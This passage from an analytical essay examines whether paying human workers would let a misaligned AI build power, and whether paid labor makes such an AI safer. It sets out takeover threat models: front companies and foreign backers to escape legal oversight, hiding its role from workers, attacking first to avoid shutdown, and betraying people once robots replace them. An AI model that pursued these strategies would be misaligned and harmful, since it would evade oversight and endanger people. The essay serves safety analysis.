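No employer fully secured reliable work. Ford came closest, but strikers shut its main plant in 1941, after its wages had fallen behind. Among the AI systems, only Truth Terminal has a "shown" rating, and that is for receiving gifts.

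The planters, the Company and Ford could own property and go to court, and they employed thousands of people for decades. The AI agents owned nothing, and the jobs they have offered have lasted months at most. The historical cases are therefore good evidence of how pay affects workers, but weak evidence that an AI could pay them.

An AI could meet many of the six conditions at once by finding a single willing company, which can hold the money, employ the workers and make the payments. This makes it more likely to meet all six than if they were separate problems. If they were separate and it had an 80 percent chance of solving each, it would solve all six only about 26 percent of the time.

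### Who stood behind the pay

Where pay kept people at work for long, someone else backed the employer. The Company had a royal charter and the British state, Ford had American courts and police, and Luna and Mona have Andon Labs. Even a $25 errand on RentAHuman relies on the site to hold the money in escrow. This backing gives workers reason to expect their wages and keeps others from taking the employer's money, land or machines. In Jamaica the courts did much more to protect the planters' land than the workers' pay, which may be part of why so many workers left.

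*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why enforcement matters with a simple game in which a buyer and a seller each decide whether to keep their side of a deal. The same payoffs apply to an employer and a worker.

| What happens | Payoffs if nobody enforces the deal | Payoffs if a court enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
| One side cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
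| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a court, an employer whose worker has done the job gets 5 by not paying and 3 by paying. The worker expects not to be paid and stays home, so both end up with 1. With a court, a side that cheats gets only 2, because it has to pay what it owed and both sides bear the cost of the lawsuit. Each side now does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does.

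Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, add that a right to make contracts is mostly useless without a right to own property, because somebody could take whatever the contract brought in. Today an AI has neither right, so a worker can count on being paid only if a person or company owes the wages.

Employers have substitutes for courts, such as reputation. An AI that always paid on time might earn workers' trust. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's finding that neighbors often settle disputes by informal norms, with little regard for the law. These norms work in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but Salib and Goldstein doubt they would work in a large economy of strangers. An AI could also pay workers every evening, so that none risked losing more than a day's wages, but daily pay would not make a promised pension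 believable.

Mexico's drug cartels are a serious counterexample, because they recruit on a large scale even though no court enforces their promises. In *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) estimate that the cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members by 2022, which would make them collectively the country's fifth-largest employer. In 2021 the cartels recruited about 19,300 people and lost 12,200 to killings and arrests.

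These numbers are uncertain because, as Rojas (2023) points out in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, the headcount depends on an assumption about how many of the dead belonged to cartels. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assume that cartel members made up 10 percent of deaths and 5 percent of arrests. Recruitment is also partly forced, according to AS/COA, an organization that covers Latin American affairs, so wages don't explain all of it.

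Still, the cartels are evidence that employers don't always need courts. They manage without them by protecting their property with guns and constantly replacing people. By these estimates, about 7 percent of members died or went to prison in a single year. A chip technician would want much more money for a job that risky, and training a replacement would take years.

### Depending on human law

The argument about forced labor was that an AI would depend on people who had reasons to resist it. An AI that hires people openly gives them fewer reasons to resist, but it depends on human law as well as human labor. It needs courts to uphold its lease, a bank to keep its account open, and police to stop thieves from stealing its servers. It can have all of these while people think it is harmless. If they came to see it as hostile, they could withdraw this support without confronting the AI or its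 workers directly.

The American sanctions regulation on North Korea, published by FindLaw, makes any transfer of blocked property "null and void" if it breaks the rules, so nobody can base a legal claim on it. A bank or other holder of the property can avoid this only by showing that it did not break the rules willfully and had no reason to suspect a violation, and by reporting the transfer promptly. Court judgments against blocked property are also void unless the government licenses them. Under a similar rule for a hostile AI, workers who had won a lawsuit over unpaid wages might be unable to collect from the frozen account. Most people would probably stop working for the AI as soon as they learned of this risk.

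Stablecoins would not get around this. Issuers covered by the 2025 stablecoin law must be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens under a lawful order, according to *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed by FinCEN and OFAC, two branches of the US Treasury. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) says issuers would also have to act on orders about tokens already circulating among people who have never dealt with the issuer. Wüst (2026) calculates in *Stablecoin Compliance Requirements Under the GENIUS Act* that the law takes effect on January 18, 2027.

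However, these powers might not cover an AI developed in California that worked through an American company. The main emergency law behind American sanctions, as FinCEN and OFAC describe it, covers threats that come at least substantially from abroad and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If the AI fell outside that law, the government would need a court order or a new law, and the AI could keep paying its workers in the meantime.

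### Borrowed backing

An AI might get around its dependence on the law by using somebody else's legal standing, whether through a friendly company, a foreign state or a hidden role.

A friendly company is the easiest to find, and Andon Labs has already filled this role twice. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna's shop belongs to a subsidiary called Vendings and Stuff, and a separate system continuously compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts the lab if Luna breaks a rule. So the company that gives Luna its legal standing also monitors it. A more careless or more sympathetic company might not monitor its AI, but its owners would still have bank accounts and offices that a court could reach. If the AI became a known danger, they would have to choose between protecting the AI and keeping their own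 property. Some might choose the AI, but an AI planning years ahead could hardly rely on that.

A foreign state could do more, because it has its own courts, police and currency and can ignore an American order to freeze an account. If it also had power plants and chip factories, it could give an AI nearly everything that the British state gave the East India Company. This seems to be the most serious objection to the idea that a hostile AI would be cut off. But the AI would still have to buy many things abroad, and other governments could forbid the sales. It would also depend on its protector, which could seize the AI's data centers after learning enough from it, just as Britain rescued the Company and then took India away from it.

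Hiding the AI's role is the easiest option, because courts will protect a front company's property and enforce its contracts as long as nobody knows that an AI directs it. North Korea's schemes lasted for years this way. But if someone found out, the AI would lose all its legal protection at once, and probably also the help of the person who had signed for it. This risk grows as the plan takes longer and involves more people.

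In each arrangement the AI still depends on people, but on fewer of them. A few executives or officials may be easier to persuade than thousands of workers, and the AI could concentrate on keeping them happy.

### Five ways to resist an employer

Paying workers instead of forcing them gives them less reason to resist, but their freedom to leave makes several kinds of resistance easier.

| Way to resist | Effect of good pay | Effect of being free to leave |
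|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Weakens it, except where the anger is about land, religion or government | Gives people something less dangerous to do |
| Strike | Weakens it where the dispute is about pay | Makes it easier, because strikers usually risk their jobs and not their lives |
| Quitting | Weakens it a great deal | Makes it legal |
| Slow work | Weakens it if the worker has a good job to lose and might get caught | Changes little |
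| Reporting the employer | Weakens it somewhat | Makes it much easier |

Wages probably work best at preventing quitting. Ford's turnover fell steeply after the raise, even if a recession helped. Their effect on revolt is less clear, since Jamaicans rebelled again after winning wages, and the Company's soldiers rebelled while being paid.

The two effects conflict most in strikes. Jamaicans who stopped work to demand wages in 1831 faced soldiers and hanging, while Ford's workers, protected by a federal law, got a contract in 1941. An AI that hires openly in a country with such a law should expect its workers to organize, however well it pays, because they can ask for more at little risk. Technicians who are hard to replace would have the most bargaining power, and they might use it to get higher pay or to find out what their employer is planning.

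Pay does little to prevent slow work if the employer notices it but doesn't act. In July, an employee at Luna's shop said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna recorded this as "no issue."

Reporting differs from the rest because one person is enough. A strike by one technician in a hundred achieves nothing, whereas a single call to the police can end a secret operation. Suppose that each of $n$ workers independently has a 1 percent chance each year of discovering the employer's secret and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

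$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

If each worker independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the employer in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten workers and about 95 percent with 300. Better pay might lower the 1 percent, since a worker who reports the employer loses the job. But a large bonus for keeping quiet suggests there is something worth reporting.

An AI could lower the risk by telling workers very little, but a job site could still report suspicious postings. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of RentAHuman's 303 postings, with one false alarm. But the rules cover things like fake accounts and impersonation, so they would not flag a posting for an electrician.

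### The comparison applied to the reply

For an AI that hires openly, the reply is fairly convincing. Some people have knowingly worked for an AI for months, and a company can supply the legal standing it lacks. Its workers have little reason to revolt, and if they strike or quit, it can bargain with them or replace most of them. But it has to keep behaving acceptably in public, because it relies on banks, courts and an employer of record, all of which can stop dealing with it. Open hiring would suit a misaligned AI while it builds up its position, but would stop working once its aims became known.

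Hidden hiring meets the same conditions less securely. Each payment can look ordinary, and the workers may be content. The kind of crime that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes might need only a few people. But a data center needs hundreds of people on site for years, and by the calculation above, one of them would probably reveal the secret. The AI could buy from ordinary suppliers instead of employing most of them itself, but it would still need a front company that those suppliers trusted.

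The comparison offers much less guidance about an AI that rules and pays its subjects. Every employer in the table was subject to some outside authority, though the Islamic State, the extremist group that seized parts of Iraq and Syria, was less so than the others. It was a hostile ruler that paid its workers. CNN (2016) reported that it paid fighters $400 to $1,200 a month, and that the engineers and technicians who kept services running could make $1,500 or more. The group got most of its money from taxes.

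Until September 2015, the Iraqi government kept paying civil servants in the territory Islamic State had captured, and the group took between 20 and 50 percent of their salaries. *Islamic State faces budget crunch, killing perks and slashing salaries* (Hinnant, Karam and George, 2016) reports that the end of these payments cost the group at least $10 million a month. Airstrikes were also destroying its cash stores and oil equipment. It halved the pay of fighters and civil servants in Raqqa, its Syrian stronghold, and some fighters in Fallujah got nothing. Morale fell and dozens of people fled one town, but a researcher who had collected the group's documents expected gradual decay rather than an internal revolt.

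The Islamic State ruled by terror as well as wages, so it is impossible to tell how much work the wages alone would have secured. Families in Fallujah said it cost $1,000 to leave, so workers there were hardly free to quit. But the example suggests that a ruler can keep a power grid running by paying skilled people, even when no court can enforce the promise to pay, and that the main risk is the ruler losing its income. An AI that had defeated every rival would not have enemies bombing its cash, as the Islamic State did.

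A ruling AI would still have trouble making its promises believable, because a ruler who can pay people can also take the money back. Salib and Goldstein note that Portugal's Inquisition could seize everything its victims owned. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, since they could not collect a debt from someone in prison. The AI might therefore have to pay in advance, or in food and medicine that people could use at once.

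The AI's subjects would also have fewer ways to resist than other paid workers. They would have no authority to report the AI to, and quitting would do little to help them if it were the only employer. It could punish strikers as Jamaica's government did. They could still work slowly or revolt, as enslaved people could, but they would have less reason to do either if they were well paid.

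## Whether paid labor would make an AI safer or more dangerous

An AI that can get work by paying for it has something to lose from a conflict with people, which might make it less dangerous than one that relies on force. But it would have fewer workers trying to stop it. People who have thought about this disagree, partly because their expectations of how long AI will need people differ widely.

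### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein think a misaligned AI and the people around it have reason to attack each other, even though both would be better off at peace. The AI's owner can shut it down or retrain it once its goals come to light, so the AI has a reason to attack first. People who foresee this have a reason to attack the AI. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

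They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, or pay people to look after its servers. Courts can enforce trades of this size. In the long run, they write, "cooperative trade generates immense value, while violence destroys it." If each trade is worth 3 to each side, for example, 1,667 trades are worth more than a surprise attack.

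Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence may not carry over to AI, because neither case involved one side building machines to replace the other.

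In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an AI of roughly human ability that only wants more paperclips. If it stole or used violence, people might shut it down, and it would get no more paperclips. If the law let it own property, it could buy paperclips openly and would have less reason to hide its goal. He expects "a perpetual arms race of mistrust" if AIs don't have such rights.

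A critic commenting on Barnett's essay replied that the AI could get more paperclips by owning property and also breaking the law. Suppose its expected wealth would double if the people mismanaging one of its contracts fell ill and died. It might secretly start a pandemic even with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Barnett answered that this would be a bad plan while people still control most of the physical world. That seems right for the near future, but it leaves open what the AI would do later.

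### Paying people to build their replacements

According to the opposing view, payment removes a safeguard, because an AI may pay people to build the robots and factories that let it do without workers. RentAHuman already pays people to record themselves doing household chores as training data for robots.

A well-paid technician who builds such robots has little reason to sabotage them or refuse the job. If a thousand others could do the same job, refusing would cost him $93,000 a year and barely delay the robots. The technicians could stop the work by refusing together, but each would be better off keeping the job while the others refused. Paying for labor could therefore shorten the time an AI depends on people.

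Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously. They describe an AI that is strong enough to threaten people but not to defeat them without heavy losses. It gets the right to own property, trades peacefully, and spends its earnings on becoming stronger. Eventually people can neither threaten it nor offer it anything worth trading for, so it attacks. By then they have no chance of winning, though they might have beaten it when it was weaker.

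To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. It could also require the AI to report how it uses its computing power. These duties might work on an AI that spends money in its own name, but they would be harder to enforce if it bought robots through an ordinary company.

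Salib and Goldstein also expect human labor to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 because she would give up $500 in legal fees to do it herself. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to free the chips for other work.

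Trading with people makes sense for an AI only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power plants and "let humans starve in the dark." This could matter, since data centers already need so much power that several Stargate sites are building their own gas plants. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that trade with people will be worth much. An AI might gain a little by hiring people but far more by taking their land.

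### Losing influence without coercion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever attacked or coerced them. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without human work. It says the fit between society and human interests has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation." For example, a government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if it lived on taxes from AI companies.

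About 60 percent of American economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that kept people in charge would tend to lose to competitors that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would give employers another reason to use AI.

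Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on investments or government payments, while more and more of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In a harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

Jamaica gives reason to doubt that being needed is enough to protect people. Planters there badly needed workers after 1838, but they responded by restricting access to land and spending heavily on police. Workers gained from being needed mainly when they could refuse the work and support themselves some other way. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which depended on human labor have done terrible things, but point out that those societies would eventually collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy that ran on AI labor would not have even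 this limit.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who lose their wages would still have votes for a time, and they could vote to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make interrupting it harder.

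If they are right, good wages would protect people's influence only while the wages lasted. People could lose control once an AI stopped hiring, even if it had paid every worker in full and broken no promises.

### A repeated game between an AI and its workers

A simple game shows how an AI's reasons for keeping its promises depend on how long it expects to need workers. Each year the AI can either pay its workers and leave everyone's property alone, or betray people and take what they have. After a betrayal, nobody will work for it again.

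Let $v$ be what the AI gains from a year of trade after paying wages, and let $B$ be its one-time gain from betrayal. Let $p$ be the chance, each year, that it will still need workers the next year. If the AI keeps faith for as long as it needs workers, it can expect to gain

$$v + pv + p^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-p}.$$

It therefore prefers keeping faith to betraying people now if

$$\frac{v}{1-p} \ge B.$$

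Suppose that a year of trade is worth 10 and betrayal is worth 100.

| Chance of still needing workers next year | Expected years of trade, including this one | Gain from keeping faith | Gain from betrayal | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 50 | 500 | 100 | Keep faith |
| 95 percent | 20 | 200 | 100 | Keep faith |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 80 percent | 5 | 50 | 100 | Betray |
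| 50 percent | 2 | 20 | 100 | Betray |

The workers are equally productive in every row. The AI loses its incentive to keep its agreements with them only because it expects to need them for less time. With these invented numbers, it would keep its agreements if it expected to depend on people for Lee's fifty years and betray them if it expected Cotra's five.

Salib and Goldstein's numbers require a higher chance that trade will continue. If each trade is worth 3 and a surprise attack is worth 5,000, that chance has to be at least 99.94 percent after each trade for trading to be worth as much as attacking. They leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But a chance that trade will end has the same effect as discounting, and if that chance is 0.1 percent after each trade, the expected total from trading can't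 exceed 3,000, however many trades are possible.

An AI could also trade with people first and betray them later. If it expected twenty years of trade, it could collect 200 from trade and then another 100 from the betrayal. Salib and Goldstein rule this out in their model by assuming that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 however long it has traded. It seems more natural to assume that the attacker keeps its earlier earnings unless the fighting destroys them. If it does keep them, an AI would have good reason to treat people well while it needed them, and people could infer little from its good behavior about what it would do afterward.

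Waiting to betray people would be risky for the AI if everyone knew the last year in which it would need workers. People would expect betrayal that year and stop cooperating the year before. The AI would expect this and betray them earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so cooperation would fail from the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed last round.

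### What could make the AI keep its word

The game includes only the AI and its workers. If the AI betrayed them, it might also lose its trade with other countries or other AIs. Suppose this trade brings in 8 a year and has a 95 percent chance of continuing each year, so it is worth 160 in total. An AI that expected to need workers for only two years would then gain 180 by cooperating with them, compared with 100 by betraying them.

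Reputation works this way only if other AIs would stop dealing with an AI that betrayed people. Barnett thinks they might, because today's best AI will one day be weaker than its successors and would want a rule that protects the weak. He compares this to people supporting protections for the elderly because they expect to grow old. His critic thinks that AIs could instead agree to take everything people own and divide it among themselves. The East India Company's history gives the critic some support, since Indian bankers trusted the company with their money while it was conquering the rulers around them.

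Uncertainty about when an AI will stop needing workers also helps protect people, because the backward reasoning requires a known last year. But this works only while the AI is uncertain too. The AI would probably be designing the robots, so it would know before its workers did whether the robots were good enough to replace them.

The law might continue to protect people after their labor stops mattering, as it already protects retired people. Barnett expects that people could retire comfortably in a world full of AIs. They would need to have property or legal claims to an income before their wages disappeared. But retired people today can rely on police and judges who mostly want to do what others respect. Barnett's critic doubts that AIs would share this motive. If they didn't, somebody else would have to watch AI police. If AIs also ran the courts, the law would bind them only as long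 as they chose to enforce it.

People could also reduce what an AI expects to gain from betrayal. If an AI thought that betrayal had only a 40 percent chance of success and would gain it nothing if it failed, $B$ in the example would fall from 100 to 40. The AI would then not betray people if it expected to need workers for at least four more years. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. This threat would not depend on the value of human labor. It could still fail if the AI disabled the system or stockpiled enough chips beforehand, and a false alarm would be very expensive.

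### Paying the AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes payments in the opposite direction, from people to an AI in exchange for not rebelling. But some AIs would be far too expensive to pay. An AI that values every extra dollar equally and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would accept nothing less than half the universe.

Forethought, a research organization, therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that extra money matters less to them the more they have. In its main example, an AI with wealth $w$ in dollars has a satisfaction, or utility, of

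$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

This can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth little more to the AI than a few hundred dollars. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Suppose also that the AI sees a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

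which holds when $x$ is more than about \$393. If the AI discounts future money at 10 percent a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI whose risk aversion was 10,000 times weaker would want about \$1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for a very capable worker.

In the repeated game, risk aversion reduces the value of betrayal. Unlike the promise of future trade, it could still deter betrayal after the AI stopped needing human labor, provided people still had money to pay the AI. But the AI has to think it is more likely to get paid than to win a rebellion, and an extremely powerful AI that was nearly certain to win would not think so. Forethought hopes to pay earlier, weaker AIs to help with safety research before more powerful ones arrive.

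Those weaker AIs would need good reason to believe the offers. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and users may send it fake offers, so Forethought recommends public commitments and a long record of paying.

The payments also must not help the AI take over. Forethought compares the danger to that of "a dictator who plies his generals with expensive wine," since wine adds little to the power of generals who already command troops. People could check what the AI bought and shut it down if it spent money suspiciously. A risk-averse AI would also avoid risky investments that might make it rich.

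But an AI can have many copies, and Forethought recommends paying each one in case the copies don't care about each other's money. A million copies earning 10 cents a day would get \$36.5 million a year, about enough to pay the permanent staff at Abilene. Forethought also says people could afford to pay a hundred times as much. That would give the copies \$3.65 billion a year, over three times the wages paid to run and supply the whole site.

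Copies of an AI would have little reason to pool their money if each cared only about its own. They might well pool it if they cared equally about each other's money, but then a single salary would have been enough. It would therefore be safer to find out whose money the copies care about before paying all of them, or to limit what they can spend together. Forethought is only cautiously optimistic that training can make AIs risk-averse, so the payments would have to be one protection among several.

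### The facts that divide the positions

These positions overlap more than they seem to. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade stops protecting people once an AI has nothing to gain from them, and someone who fears that paid labor would make an AI more dangerous can accept that it is unlikely to attack workers it will need for fifty years. The table lists the facts in dispute.

| Question | Payment is safer if | Payment is more dangerous if |
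|---|---|---|
| How long will the AI expect to need people? | Decades | A few years |
| What will it be short of? | Chips, which people can live without | Energy or land, which people need |
| What would other AIs do after a betrayal? | Stop trading with the AI | Share the gains |
| What will people still have when wages stop? | Property, votes and courts that work | Little besides their labor |
| Does the AI prefer a safe income to a gamble? | Yes | No |

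The fourth question matters most to Kulveit and colleagues, because people can lose influence whatever the AI's motives are. The other questions matter more if the AI is deciding whether to betray people.

The answers may also change over time, and the first will probably get worse as robots improve. So an AI's good treatment of its workers is weaker evidence about the future if it is also paying them to automate their jobs.

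Researchers can already start studying the last question by offering models choices between safe and risky payments, although a misaligned model might hide its real preferences. Robot performance in power plants and chip factories would give some warning about the first. It is much harder to test how other AIs would respond to a betrayal, because an experiment with small sums may not show what they would do if they could divide everything people own.
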